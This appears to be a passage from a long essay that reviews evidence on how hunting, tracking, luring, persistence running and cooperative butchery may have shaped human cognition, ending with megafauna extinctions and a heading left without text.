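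Shaw-Williams's main evidence is the Laetoli footprints in Tanzania, which three hominins left in volcanic ash about 3.66 million years ago. One adult stepped almost exactly in the prints of a slightly larger one. Shaw-Williams argues that this is hard to do while walking right behind a leader with a longer stride, and suggests that a female with a child was tracking her absent partner. That is a guess, because although the prints show careful following, a walker can use someone else's prints for safe footing without any theory of mind. Shaw-Williams notes that bears also step in existing prints in deep snow, though he says they do it by feel.

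San children can pick out their mother's footprints by the age of four, which fits the idea that people read human tracks before they read animal tracks. But the children see her prints every day, so this may only reflect practice. Lenssen-Erz and Pastoors say that trained trackers can apply the skill equally to human and animal tracks, which fits either order. If Shaw-Williams is right, hunters used an ability that had developed among companions, as they may have done with the ability to judge what another creature sees.

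### Luring prey

Moser and colleagues, who propose that deceiving prey helped shape the human mind, investigated how common the practice is. They searched the Human Relations Area Files, a database of ethnographic texts that then covered 326 societies, for words such as "decoy", "lure", "imitate" and "deceive" in passages about food, farming, livestock and ideas about nature. Among the 2,861 hits, they found 357 examples of aggressive mimicry in 145 societies.

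| Way of life | Societies in the database | Societies with aggressive mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 58 | 51 (88%) |
| Mainly hunter-gatherers | 26 | 14 (54%) |
| Horticulturalists (small-scale growers) | 53 | 26 (49%) |
| All others, including herders and farmers | 189 | 54 (29%) |

Hunters most often deceived the prey's hearing (37% of examples) or sight (32%). A Chukchi seal hunter in Siberia wore a sealskin hat shaped like a seal's head and scratched the ice with a tool fitted with seal claws as he crept closer. When the Kimam of New Guinea approached kangaroos, they stamped on the ground to imitate the animals' jumping.

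The true number of societies is probably higher than 145. Many ethnographers had little interest in hunting methods, so a society may have used a method that its ethnographer never recorded. Moser and colleagues also did not search for words such as "trap", "bait" and "snare", which would have turned up more cases. But their definition is broad enough to include baited fishing lines and torches that attract fish, neither of which requires a hunter to imitate anything. Without fishing, 283 examples remain. Neighbouring societies may also have copied one another, so the 145 societies can't be counted as 145 separate inventions.

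The survey's finding that nearly all recent hunter-gatherers lure prey does not show how old the practice is. The finding is about as likely if luring is 50,000 years old as if it is two million years old, because a useful trick can spread quickly or people can invent it independently in many places. Foragers on several continents hunt with bows, for example, but nobody concludes that early *Homo* had them. The oldest physical evidence of luring that Moser and colleagues cite is about 3,000 years old, from Micronesia. Luring could be far older, since a bird call leaves no trace and a sealskin hat rots.

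Many lures require hunters only to predict an animal's behaviour, without modelling its mind. The Sirionó of the Amazon found that a mother alligator comes out of the water when her young cry, so they attracted her with a captured young one or by imitating its cry. *On the origins of empathy for other species* (Moser, Works in Progress, 2023) describes a Piro hunter in Peru who wounded one bird with a blowgun. Its distress calls brought back the rest of the flock each time they fled, until he had killed them all. He could rely on the flock returning without knowing why it did.

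Some hunters do describe modelling the minds of their prey. The anthropologist Rane Willerslev, who studied the Yukaghir of Siberia, quotes a hunter's advice on catching sables, small forest predators with valuable fur: "You need to think like this: 'What would attract my curiosity as a sable?'" The quotation does not show whether his lures worked better than lures another hunter had copied from his father.

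Hunters benefit from predicting prey accurately, but they sometimes also feel ashamed of killing it, which doesn't help them. Another Yukaghir told Willerslev that when he killed an elk or a bear he sometimes felt he had "killed someone human". Moser and colleagues suggest that such sympathy comes with understanding prey well enough to deceive them. It may also arise because people evolved to understand one another and cannot fully stop doing so with animals. The /Gwi attribute human characteristics most to mammals and least to invertebrates, which fits this second explanation slightly better.

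### Running an animal down

Moser also says in his essay that humans became the most effective predator on the planet "simply with our brains". In the endurance-running hypothesis, the body matters much more. In 1984 David Carrier proposed that running prey to exhaustion in the heat had shaped human evolution. Twenty years later, Dennis Bramble and Daniel Lieberman listed bodily features that help with long-distance running, including large buttock muscles, a bigger Achilles tendon and larger leg joints. *Ethnography and ethnohistory support the efficiency of hunting through endurance running* (Morin and Winterhalder, 2024) summarizes both arguments. These running features begin to appear in *Homo* at least 1.8 million years ago. Humans also have an advantage in breathing, because a galloping animal has to breathe in time with its stride, which limits how well it can cool itself by panting.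 Human runners can vary their breathing rhythm, and they lose heat mainly by sweating.

Bramble and Lieberman thought early *Homo* might have run mostly to reach carcasses before other scavengers, because chasing live animals could have used too much energy for too little meat. Liebenberg's observations suggest that the chase can be worthwhile. He recorded ten persistence hunts between 1985 and 2001, and five succeeded. A man named Karoha ran eight of the ten for film crews, chasing a gemsbok once and kudu seven times.

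| Karoha's kudu hunts | Distance | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1998 | 35 km | 3 h 35 min | Killed |
| 5 October 2001 | 25.5 km | 4 h 6 min | Failed |
| 6 October 2001 | 33 km | 4 h 57 min | Killed |
| 9 October 2001 | 17.3 km | 3 h 40 min | Failed |
| 10 October 2001 | 20.5 km | 4 h 52 min | Failed |
| 12 October 2001 | 35.2 km | 6 h 38 min | Failed |
| 13 October 2001 | 25.1 km | 3 h 50 min | Killed |

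The hunters gave up mainly because they lost the trail, so stamina was not enough. On 10 October, Karoha lost a tiring kudu's tracks in a herd of eland. On 12 October, he covered slightly more ground than on his longest successful hunt. His companions !Nate and /Uase had dropped out by two in the afternoon, in temperatures of up to 42 °C, but Karoha kept going until after six. By then the kudu had mixed with females and with a herd of hartebeest, and he left the trail for the next day.

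Prediction would not have been enough either, since a rested kudu easily outruns a man. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a kudu has to flee 16 times before it collapses, and each time the hunter has a 95% chance of finding the trail again. His chance of killing it is

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

If better prediction raises the hunter's chance of finding the trail each time to 98%, he succeeds 72% of the time. If he is instead fit enough to catch up sooner, the kudu rests less and collapses after eight flights, and he succeeds 66% of the time. With both advantages, he succeeds 85% of the time.

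Trackers base some of their predictions simply on how prey tend to behave. When a herd flees, the weakest kudu usually breaks away to hide, so trackers watch both sides of the trail for a single set of prints leaving it. Many hoofed animals also flee in an arc. Karoha's last kudu, for example, died only 1.5 km from where the 25 km chase began. A hunter who expects the arc can cut across it.

Liebenberg's success rates are hard to interpret. The crews used a vehicle to find fresh tracks and let the runners refill their water bottles, which made the hunts easier. They also asked for hunts the men would not normally have attempted. When Liebenberg leaves out five such hunts, four of the remaining five are successes. But the excluded hunts include four failures and only one success, and five hunts are too few to establish a rate.

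He also compared hunting methods over 46 days without dogs or film crews. Averaged over the whole period, two persistence hunts brought in about 5 kg of meat a day, while 41 attempts with bow and arrow brought in 2.9 kg a day. The persistence hunts killed two kudu, so one failure would have halved their yield. Over another five days, hunting with dogs brought in almost 25 kg a day.

### How common was it?

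Critics doubt that such hunts were ever common. Lieberman and colleagues write that Travis Pickering and Henry Bunn pointed out that recent hunter-gatherers rarely run to hunt or scavenge. *Variation in Foot Strike Patterns during Running among Habitually Barefoot Populations* reports that the Hadza of Tanzania do not hunt this way. According to Popular Science, there is "no hard evidence" that ancient humans hunted this way. Laboratory studies also contradict Carrier's belief that running a given distance takes a person nearly the same energy at any speed.

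Morin and Winterhalder answer the objection about energy with a formula for the net return from a pursuit:

return per hour = (*E* − *c* × *t*) / *t*

Here *E* is the energy in the meat, *c* is the energy the hunter uses per hour, and *t* is the length of the pursuit in hours. A gemsbok provides about 160,000 kilocalories. Running 40 km instead of walking it uses an extra 420 kilocalories, or about 0.3% of that. The time saved matters much more. Suppose a hunter could catch the animal either by walking 8 km in two hours or by running 16 km in 1.6 hours. If one pursuit in four fails either way, running brings in about 74,500 kilocalories per hour and walking about 59,900.

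This is a good reply to the claim that running wastes energy, but it does not show that early hominins would have succeeded in three hunts out of four. That success rate depends on tracking ability, which the formula assumes.

To find out how widespread the practice was, Morin and Winterhalder searched more than 8,000 documents, including travellers' memoirs, missionaries' accounts and ethnographies. They found 391 descriptions from 272 places around the world. About 86% date from before 1950, which helps explain why later anthropologists thought the method was rare. By the time they were working, hunters had rifles, horses and more dogs, and large prey had become scarcer.

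Travellers may have written down only exceptional feats. The evidence best protected against this bias comes from western North America, where anthropologists in the 1930s and 1940s went through standard lists of customs with Native American elders. The elders described life in their parents' and grandparents' time, and those from 114 of 141 societies reported that their people had run game down. They may have flattered their ancestors, but they were answering a set question, so the high share does not just reflect a search for good stories.

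The survey also shows that the method works outside hot, open country. Around 40% of the descriptions come from groups living in forests, and 31% involve snow. An old Gwich'in man in northwestern North America recalled that young hunters used to chase moose on snowshoes all day. Such a hunt requires both stamina and snowshoes, which someone had to invent. Many of the best examples of human physical ability therefore also depend on reasoning about objects.

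Morin and Winterhalder estimated the returns from running animals down in 71 cases and found that they largely overlapped with the returns from other hunting methods. But few of the original writers recorded how long a hunt lasted, how many people took part or how often hunts failed, so Morin and Winterhalder had to turn loose descriptions into numbers and assume a success rate of 50% or 75%. Their survey is good evidence that many peoples ran animals down, but weaker evidence that doing so was as productive as other methods.

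### Age, strength and skill

In Kaplan's figures, men's hunting output stays high into their forties, although speed and strength peak in young adulthood. This suggests that experience makes up for some bodily decline.

!Nam!kabe was probably at least in his mid-forties when he ran down a kudu in 1985, since his son !Nate was then about 29. Five years later, when Liebenberg joined the chase in which !Nate ran down a kudu, !Nam!kabe could no longer run far. He said afterwards that the younger men had not needed to run so fast, and that a hunter could walk part of the way. His advice suggests that an experienced hunter can succeed with less speed, though he still needs the stamina to follow an animal for hours.

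Hunters in the same age group can also differ widely in success. *The Origin of Science* reports data that the anthropologist Richard Lee collected among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. Among men aged 15 to 38, 17% made 70% of the kudu kills, and almost half had never killed one. Among older men, the more successful half made 70% of the kills.

Large differences in hunting success between men of the same age suggest that skill matters a great deal, but luck can produce them too. If 20 equally good hunters made 20 kills between them, we would expect chance alone to leave about seven with none and give the ten most successful more than four-fifths of the kills. Luck evens out over many kills, which may be why the older men's results were less unequal. To separate skill from strength and luck, researchers would need to follow the same hunters for years, measure their fitness and test their tracking.

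*Cultural variation in running techniques among non-industrial societies* concludes that people everywhere have bodies suited to distance running but need to learn and practise to run well. A young man's hunting results may therefore improve as he learns both to run and to track.

### Hunting alone and together

Groups have an advantage even when one man finishes the hunt. Several trackers can follow a trail much faster than one, and the fittest can save his strength while the others do most of the tracking. Morin and Winterhalder also found hunts in which runners took turns, or a companion on high ground signalled which way the animal had gone. A runner who gets a signal doesn't need to predict the animal's route, so good communication can partly replace understanding the prey.

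The best figures on group hunting come from communal drives, in which many people force animals towards waiting hunters or a barrier. Morin, Bird and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Humans Hunt Cooperatively?*, analysed 139 cases with usable numbers. In some circumstances, drives brought in more food per hour than encounter hunting, in which hunters search for prey and pursue what they find. In others, drives reduced the risk of coming home with nothing. This gives some support to theories that dealing with partners mattered more than dealing with prey in the evolution of intelligence. However, people probably organize drives when herds are close and easy to trap, so the figures may exaggerate how much cooperation itself adds.

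A drive also requires little mind-modelling once everyone knows where to stand, because people can agree on positions beforehand and rely on prey running from noise. Hunters need to understand their partners more when planning the drive, when someone has to persuade others to come, notice who has misunderstood and settle how to divide the meat.

### Why living foragers are not living ancestors

Field studies show what people can do with modern brains, language and inherited techniques, all of which early *Homo* may have lacked. Karoha could carry water in a plastic bottle, and Liebenberg thinks that persistence hunting was impossible before people had some kind of water container. Recent foragers also have projectile weapons, and contact with farmers and herders has changed the way many of them live. If they seldom run after prey, that may be because bows or dogs have made it unnecessary.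 Their skill at tracking may also come from knowledge that built up long after the human brain had reached its present size.

*The relevance of persistence hunting to human evolution* (Liebenberg, 2008) suggests that sophisticated persistence hunting helped modern human intellectual abilities evolve. But in 2006 Liebenberg wrote that the efficient form, which works in difficult terrain, might have appeared only very recently. If so, it came too late to explain most of the brain's growth. Early *Homo* could still have practised a simpler form on open, sandy ground, where footprints are easy to follow and behaviour-reading may have been enough.

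Liebenberg proposes that animal bones could help date the change from systematic to speculative tracking. Systematic trackers should mostly have caught grassland animals on soft ground, while speculative trackers could also have followed animals into woodland. At Klasies River Mouth in South Africa, the archaeologist Lewis Binford saw a late increase in the hunting or trapping of animals that live in cover, which might mark the change. But people can trap woodland animals without following them, so the bones would be evidence of speculative tracking only if they came from animals that people had pursued.

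## Fossils and archaeology of early hunting

If hunting enlarged the human brain, hominins must have been hunting before most of that growth. Archaeologists may be able to check this from butchered bones and weapons, which they can date, but not from studies of living hunters. The table lists the main finds alongside the brain volumes that Tattersall and colleagues collected.

| Find | Age | Nearest brain volume |
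|---|---|---|
| Cut-marked bones at Gona, Ethiopia | about 2.6 million years | 446 ml (*A. afarensis*, somewhat earlier) |
| Butchered antelopes at Kanjera South, Kenya, and Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania | 2.0 to 1.8 million years | 640 ml (Dmanisi) |
| Spears and butchered horses at Schöningen, Germany | about 200,000 years | 1,415 ml (Neanderthals) |
| Butchered elephants at Neumark-Nord, Germany | about 125,000 years | 1,415 ml (Neanderthals) |

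About four-fifths of the growth in brain size from *A. afarensis* to the Neanderthals came after hominins butchered the antelopes at Olduvai. If those hominins were hunters, hunting began early enough to explain most of the growth. If they were only scavengers, and big-game hunting began much nearer the time of the Neanderthals, it came too late to do so. Meat could have fed a growing brain in either case, as fruit may in monkeys, but scavengers would not have benefited from outwitting live prey.

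### Reading butchered bones

In the 1960s many anthropologists believed that hunting had made humans intelligent. Hunters had to learn how animals behave, tell one another about it and organize the killing of big game, so selection would have favoured the cleverer ones. According to *Guts and Brains* (Roebroeks, Aiello and Leonard, 2007), the archaeologist Lewis Binford reinterpreted the most important sites in the early 1980s and concluded that hominins had mainly scavenged until modern humans appeared. The hunting theory was also losing support because it gave women hardly any part in human evolution. Later work with Binford's own methods showed that Neanderthals were proficient hunters of large game, and he came to agree. However, *Guts and Brains* still found no unambiguous evidence that hominins hunted before about half a million years ago.

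Archaeologists start with the marks on the bones. Where a tooth mark lies on top of a cut mark, the hominins reached the carcass before the carnivore did. Big cats strip the upper leg bones quickly, so if those bones have many cuts, the hominins arrived while the meat was still on them. FLK Zinj, a 1.84-million-year-old site at Olduvai, has many such cuts and has been at the centre of the dispute for decades.

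In *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic*, Domínguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2021) compared cuts on bones from FLK Zinj and two other Olduvai sites with cuts made in experiments. In some experiments people butchered whole deer and sheep with stone tools, and in others they cut scraps from animals that lions had eaten. Most of the computer programs trained on the experimental bones matched all three sites to the whole carcasses. The result was less clear when the researchers added artificial carcasses to make the comparison more varied. One program's confidence fell from about 90% to between 51% and 63%.

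Even a perfect match would not prove hunting, because a hominin who drove a lion off a fresh kill would butcher the same whole carcass, and leave the same cuts, as one who had speared the animal. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues also report that hyenas, rather than cats, made nearly all the tooth marks at one of the sites. This does not rule out hominins taking kills from cats, because a cat that lost its kill before eating much would leave few marks.

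### The ages of the dead

Bunn and Gurtov (2014), in *Prey mortality profiles indicate that Early Pleistocene Homo at Olduvai was an ambush predator*, tried to close this gap by estimating the ages of the prey from their teeth. Different ways of getting a carcass should produce different mixtures of ages. Serengeti lions kill a high proportion of old wildebeest. Accidents should also kill many weak animals, and to check this they estimated age at death from 175 skulls of wildebeest that had drowned while crossing a lake. Ambush hunters take whatever comes past, so the mixture of ages among their kills should resemble that of a living herd.

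| Sample | Young | Prime adults | Old adults | Prime adults for each old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large antelopes at FLK Zinj | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Living Serengeti wildebeest herd | 82 | 104 | 17 | 6.1 |
| Impala shot by Hadza hunters | 15 | 31 | 4 | 7.8 |
| Wildebeest killed by Serengeti lions | 50 | 78 | 62 | 1.3 |
| Wildebeest drowned in Lake Masek | 8 | 100 | 67 | 1.5 |

The antelopes at FLK Zinj resemble the herd and the Hadza kills much more than they resemble the lion kills. Bunn and Gurtov conclude that hominins ambushed them, perhaps from low branches beside game trails, since hoofed animals look for danger on the ground. A wooden spear could have killed an antelope at five to ten metres. Nobody has found a spear that old, but wood rarely survives, and wear on stone tools from about 1.5 million years ago shows that hominins were working wood.

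This is a clever test, but it depends on only 19 animals. If one of the twelve prime adults had been old, the difference from the lion kills would no longer have been statistically significant. Bunn and Gurtov call the difference from the drowned wildebeest significant too, but by their own calculation a difference at least that large would occur by chance 8% of the time, above the usual limit of 5%. However, Bunn (2015) found similar ages in two larger collections, one of 125 animals and one of 32. The smaller of these comes from Olduvai and is about 1.3 million years old.

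*Bovid mortality patterns from Kanjera South, Homa Peninsula, Kenya and FLK-Zinj* (Oliver, Plummer and colleagues, 2019) compares the same Olduvai antelopes with those from Kanjera South. FLK Zinj lay in woodland and Kanjera in open grassland, which offered little cover for an ambush. Half the antelopes at Kanjera were juveniles, which are easier to run down over a short distance. Hominins probably hunted the small antelopes, because carnivores in open country eat small carcasses too quickly to leave much to scavenge. Heads are unusually common among the remains of the large antelopes. Other carnivores often leave the head, so the hominins probably scavenged some of these animals.

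Oliver and colleagues accept that hominins at FLK Zinj ambushed prey, but they think theft from other predators deserves reconsideration. Lions in Zambia's Kafue National Park take more prime adults than Serengeti lions do, and the uncertainty range for FLK Zinj overlaps with the Kafue figures. Some sabre-toothed cats probably hunted alone in woodland, where a group of hominins might have driven them off their kills. Nobody can observe which ages of prey sabre-toothed cats preferred, so the comparison with lions can't rule out theft from them. The bones make it unlikely that these hominins lived on leftovers. Hunting explains how they got whole carcasses better than theft does, but not by a wide margin.

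### Taking meat from other scavengers

In *Confrontational scavenging as a possible source for language and cooperation* (2011), Bickerton and Szathmáry argue that scavenging elephant-sized carcasses itself demanded new mental abilities. A dead elephant's hide is too tough for any carnivore's teeth until gases inside the body split it, which takes at least several hours. Hominins with sharp stone flakes could cut it open sooner, if they could keep other scavengers away.

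The proposal needs enough dead elephants. Bickerton and Szathmáry suppose that a band ranged over 1,000 square kilometres, with up to one elephant per square kilometre and a lifespan of 70 years:

deaths per year = 1,000 × 1 / 70 ≈ 14

That is slightly more than one a month. At 0.3 per square kilometre, the density they cite for two present-day parks, the figure falls to about four a year, although other large animals would have added to the supply.

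A few foragers who found a carcass could not butcher it and fight off large carnivores at the same time. They had to fetch the rest of the band, who could not see the carcass and had no obvious reason to leave what they were doing. Bickerton and Szathmáry think this need to recruit others favoured signals about things out of sight, which bees and ants also have but other primates lack, and that language grew from those signals. Recruitment also favoured cooperation because, as in the stag hunt, everyone might go hungry if too few people came. In this account, the minds of partners and rival scavengers mattered, but not those of prey, which were already dead.

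The evidence for the scavenging account is thin. Bickerton and Szathmáry point out that after about two million years ago, tooth marks more often lie on top of cut marks. They favor scavenging over hunting as the explanation because no adequate weapons are known from that time. But the absence of wooden spears is weak evidence, and the large antelopes at FLK Zinj weighed roughly 110 to 340 kilograms, so lions could have opened them right away. A forager could also have led companions to the carcass without any signal that described it. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues add that stealing food is risky, and that most animals that steal do so only to supplement what they find or kill themselves.

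### Hominins as prey

Carnivores ate some early members of *Homo*. Vegara-Riquelme, Baquedano and Domínguez-Rodrigo (2025), in *Early humans and the balance of power*, examined tooth marks on two fossils from Olduvai that they assign to *Homo habilis*. According to Live Science's *Leopards ate our ancient human ancestors' faces, AI analysis reveals*, one was the lower jaw of a juvenile and the other the upper jaw of an adult. The team trained image-recognition software on marks made by living carnivores, and it classified the marks on both jaws as leopard marks.

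In allAfrica's *AI Reveals Which Predators Chewed Ancient Humans' Bones*, Domínguez-Rodrigo argues that *H. habilis* probably did not kill the antelopes at Olduvai, because a hunter usually isn't hunted. One *H. habilis* skeleton came from an individual less than a metre tall, with a body still suited to climbing. He thinks the hunter may have been the larger *H. erectus*, which was already living in Africa about two million years ago. His team found a 1.85-million-year-old hand bone at Olduvai that looks more like one from *H. erectus*.

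The argument is weaker than the finding. Cheetahs are excellent hunters, and lions still kill them. A leopard may also have scavenged a hominin that had died of something else. The software could only match marks to the carnivores in its training data, which did not include the extinct cats of the time. Researchers also disagree about the adult jaw, OH 65. Domínguez-Rodrigo chose it as one of the clearest examples of *H. habilis*, but Bunn and Gurtov use it as evidence that a larger species, more capable of hunting, lived at Olduvai. If they are right, a leopard may have eaten a member of that larger species.

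In Rice University's *Rice anthropologist among first to use AI to uncover new clues*, Domínguez-Rodrigo says that the first growth of the brain "doesn't mean we mastered everything immediately". In Alexander's model, control of the environment increased before brain size or along with it. It would count against the model if leopards still regularly ate hominins with slightly enlarged brains. But two individuals can't show that this happened regularly, and if *H. habilis* was a side branch rather than our ancestor, we can learn little from its fate about the line that led to us.

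### The Schöningen spears

The evidence for hunting is much stronger for the Neanderthals. At Schöningen, on the shore of a former lake, archaeologists found nine wooden spears, a lance and six double-pointed sticks among the remains of more than 50 butchered horses. These are the oldest complete hunting weapons known. Hardly anyone doubts that the people who left them hunted.

Their age has been less certain. Early estimates put the spears at about 400,000 years, and later ones at about 300,000. Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior*, reduced this to about 200,000. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, some of which change to the right-handed form after death, so the share of right-handed ones rises with age. Hutson and colleagues measured this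 share in four opercula, the small lids snails use to close their shells, from sediment blocks kept frozen since the original excavation.

Warmth speeds up this change, so they compared the lids with others from places with similar past temperatures. The share was slightly higher than at a German site about 125,000 years old and much lower than at two German sites about 400,000 years old. It was close to the share at a Danish site from the warm period that ended around 200,000 years ago. Four lids are a small sample, and the set of comparison sites is still growing. But the earlier estimates came from layers below the spears, which could give only a maximum age.

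The new date means that Neanderthals made the spears, rather than the earlier *Homo heidelbergensis*. It also places Schöningen among several sites where hunters concentrated on one species, such as wild cattle at Biache-Saint-Vaast in France. Hutson and colleagues think that concentrating on a single species became regular practice around that time, and that it required "wholly collaborative and group-minded efforts". If they are right about the date, this kind of hunting began after brains had nearly reached their full size, so it cannot explain most of the growth. Either of the older dates would lead to the same conclusion.

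The weakest step is inferring the number of hunters from the number of horses. According to *A double-pointed wooden throwing stick from Schöningen, Germany*, the excavators first interpreted the site as one mass hunt. Hutson and colleagues instead see repeated ambushes, each on a whole family of horses. A lone hunter would probably have killed one horse while the others escaped, so several people must have taken part, but the bones do not show whether there were five or fifty.

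### The elephants of Neumark-Nord

Straight-tusked elephants were the largest land animals of their time. An adult male could weigh 13 tonnes, about twice as much as an African elephant. *Hunting and processing of straight-tusked elephants 125.000 years ago* (Gaudzinski-Windheuser, Kindler and colleagues, 2023) examines 3,122 bones and teeth from at least 57 of these elephants, which miners and archaeologists uncovered beside a former lake.

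Neanderthals butchered these elephants very carefully, removing even the scraps of meat, cutting through to reach the brain and taking apart the feet to get at the fatty cushions inside. Carnivores gnawed few of the bones, and seem to have done so only after the Neanderthals were finished. Of 35 elephants whose age earlier researchers could determine, 94% were over 25 years old, and an unusual number were male. No known natural cause of death produces such a mixture. Living bull elephants spend much of their time alone, so hunters who targeted bulls would have got the most meat without facing a herd.

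Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues suggest that the hunters trapped the elephants in pits or mud and killed them with thrusting spears. This is the least certain part of the reconstruction. Spear wounds at the site have been found on fallow deer but not on elephants, and heavy males might have got stuck in the mud more often than females without being driven there. Even if they did, people still had to kill the trapped animals or reach them soon after they died, and they did so dozens of times over many generations.

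To estimate the size of the group, the researchers worked out how much food one ten-tonne male provided. They arrived at 2,500 daily portions for an adult, after allowing for the fact that people fall ill if they eat too much lean meat. The food would last

days = 2,500 / number of adults

A band of 25 would have had enough food for 100 days, and a hundred adults enough for 25. Finishing it in a week would have taken more than 350 people. Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues infer that the Neanderthals either lived in groups larger than the usual estimate of about 25 or knew how to preserve meat. They also mention the possibility that scattered bands gathered for the occasion, as some recent foragers have done.

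A permanent group of a hundred must manage far more relationships than a band of 25 that smokes its meat, and the calculation can't distinguish between them. It also assumes that the Neanderthals ate the meat they cut off. The careful butchery makes large-scale waste unlikely, but nobody has found smoking racks or meat stores. Elephant hunting was probably not limited to one site. *Widespread evidence for elephant exploitation by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* (Gaudzinski-Windheuser, Kindler and Roebroeks, 2023) reports similar butchery at two other sites on the North European plain.

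### Throwing

People can throw much harder and more accurately than any ape. According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, apes usually throw underarm, over short distances and with poor aim. When a person throws, the turning trunk passes energy to the shoulder, which redirects it down the arm so that the object accelerates most as it leaves the hand.

The biologist Neil Roach and his colleagues studied the throwing motion in 2013. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues write that fast throwing depends on a tall and mobile waist, a twist in the upper arm bone, and a shoulder socket that faces sideways. All three first appear together in *H. erectus*, from about two million years ago. Its upper arm bone had less twist than ours, and nobody knows how much this limited its throwing.

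The date fits Bingham's theory that forceful throwing made it safe to punish cheats and so made large-scale cooperation possible. If shoulders like ours had first appeared 300,000 years ago, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. But the anatomy doesn't show what hominins threw things at. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues infer that selection favoured throwing for hunting. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* suggests that throwing may have begun with defence, for example of carcasses against scavengers. The same shoulder would work for punishment, hunting or defence, so the fossils are about equally likely under all three accounts. Bickerton and Szathmáry allow that hominin scavengers may have turned their projectiles on companions who failed to help, but think such punishment was "rather casual" at that stage.

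### What kind of advantage is a spear?

Throwing counts as a bodily capability, but hunting with a thrown spear also takes reasoning about objects, because someone has to choose the wood, shape it and foresee how it will fly. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* points out that a hunter who throws a spear is no longer holding it when it strikes, so he must also learn what his throw did from how the animal behaves.

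A spear may also be a product of culture. A plain spear is poor evidence of cumulative culture, because a clever person could think of sharpening a stick without help. But most hunters surely learned from others how to make a good spear. That knowledge would then have outlasted its inventor, and a hunter of ordinary intelligence could have carried a better weapon than he could have designed himself.

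If a hunt needed strength, intelligence and culture to succeed, it makes little sense to divide the credit for the kill among them. But we can ask what difference a change in one of them made. If hominins began to kill larger animals after a new weapon spread, and their bodies and brains had not changed, the improvement was cultural, even though using the weapon took strength and intelligence.

### Coordination without a record of thought

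Bones can show that several people worked together. On some of the Neumark-Nord elephants, the cuts on the left and right sides of one animal differ so much in shape that different tools must have made them, possibly used by different butchers. The amount of meat and the fact that hunters killed whole horse families also suggest cooperation. The evidence is weaker for the earlier sites. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues think that getting whole carcasses at Olduvai required several individuals who intended to cooperate and expected a share, but *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* treats the link between regular meat-eating and food sharing as unresolved.

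But predators can hunt together without modelling each other's minds, as the lions of Etosha and the simulated predators show. An archaeologist who found butchered bones like those at Schöningen might therefore infer a plan where there was none. Neanderthals very probably understood one another's intentions, since living humans do and apes do to a lesser degree. But that inference comes from comparing living species, and the horse bones add little evidence for it.

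The same is true of the minds of prey. A hominin who waited on a branch above a game trail may have reasoned that antelopes do not expect danger from above, or may only have learned that this was a good place to wait. Either way, the hominin would have killed prime adults and cut the meat from the same bones. A find could favour mind-modelling only if a hunter who had merely learned how prey behave would have been unlikely to leave it. The remains of a decoy would not be enough, since *Portia* spiders also use false signals. Archaeologists would need signs that hunters got a new lure right the first time, but such brief events rarely leave a trace in deposits that formed over decades or centuries.

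## Human expansion and the decline of other species

Fifty thousand years ago, giant relatives of the wombat lived in Australia, and mammoths and giant ground sloths lived in the Americas. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 recent species of land-dwelling plant-eaters that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Small animals, plants and sea creatures lost very few species over the same period. No other extinction in the past 66 million years affected the largest animals so disproportionately.

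If people caused these losses, they had enormous power over other species long before they had metal or writing. But harming other species is different from controlling them, and the hunters who killed the last mammoths probably did not mean to exterminate them.

### Where the large animals disappeared

*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) maps 177 species of large mammal (10 kilograms or more) that died out worldwide or on a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table combines the paper's counts with dates from Svenning and colleagues. The counts add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from several continents.

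| Continent | Large mammals lost | Hominins before *Homo sapiens* | Main period of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Yes, from the beginning | No clear peak |
| Asia | 38 | Yes | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region |
| Europe | 19 | Yes | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by region |
| Australasia | 26 | No | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| North America | 43 | No | From 20,000–15,000 years ago |
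| South America | 62 | No | From 20,000–15,000 years ago |

Losses were worst where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive. The islands of Madagascar and New Zealand, which people reached much later than Australia, also fit this pattern. Madagascar lost its largest animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. Sandom and colleagues found that the history of human settlement explained far more of the variation in losses between countries than climate did, and that climate mattered only in Eurasia.

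Africa may have lost fewer species because its animals had evolved alongside hominin hunters and were wary of them. Or early hominins may have already wiped out the most vulnerable African species. A study of 3,327 fossil records, described in SciTechDaily's *Africa’s Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans* (2026), weakens this second explanation. The number of giant plant-eating species in Africa began to fall millions of years before hominins could hunt them, mainly because new species evolved too slowly to replace the old ones.

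The theory of the cognitive niche predicts the heavy losses among animals that had never met people. But much simpler predators also devastate animals that do not recognize them. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam by accident around 1950, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Losses among unprepared prey are therefore weak evidence that intelligence in particular gave humans their advantage. Unlike any snake, however, humans have caused such losses on every continent, from the Arctic to the tropics.

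Slow breeding helps to explain why the largest animals suffered most. Suppose a population of 10,000 elephants can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters kill 6% a year. The population shrinks by about 1% a year and falls below 100 after roughly 460 years. The hunters kill 600 animals in the first year and only about six a year by the end. Rabbits breed fast enough to make up for the same rate of hunting. Since a small excess of deaths over births is enough, people did not need to be highly skilled hunters to exterminate elephants.

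Intelligence did not protect prey species from extinction either. Elephants and their relatives are among the most intelligent mammals, but only two or three of the 17 species alive 126,000 years ago remain, depending on whether African forest elephants count as a separate species.

### How much of the loss did people cause?

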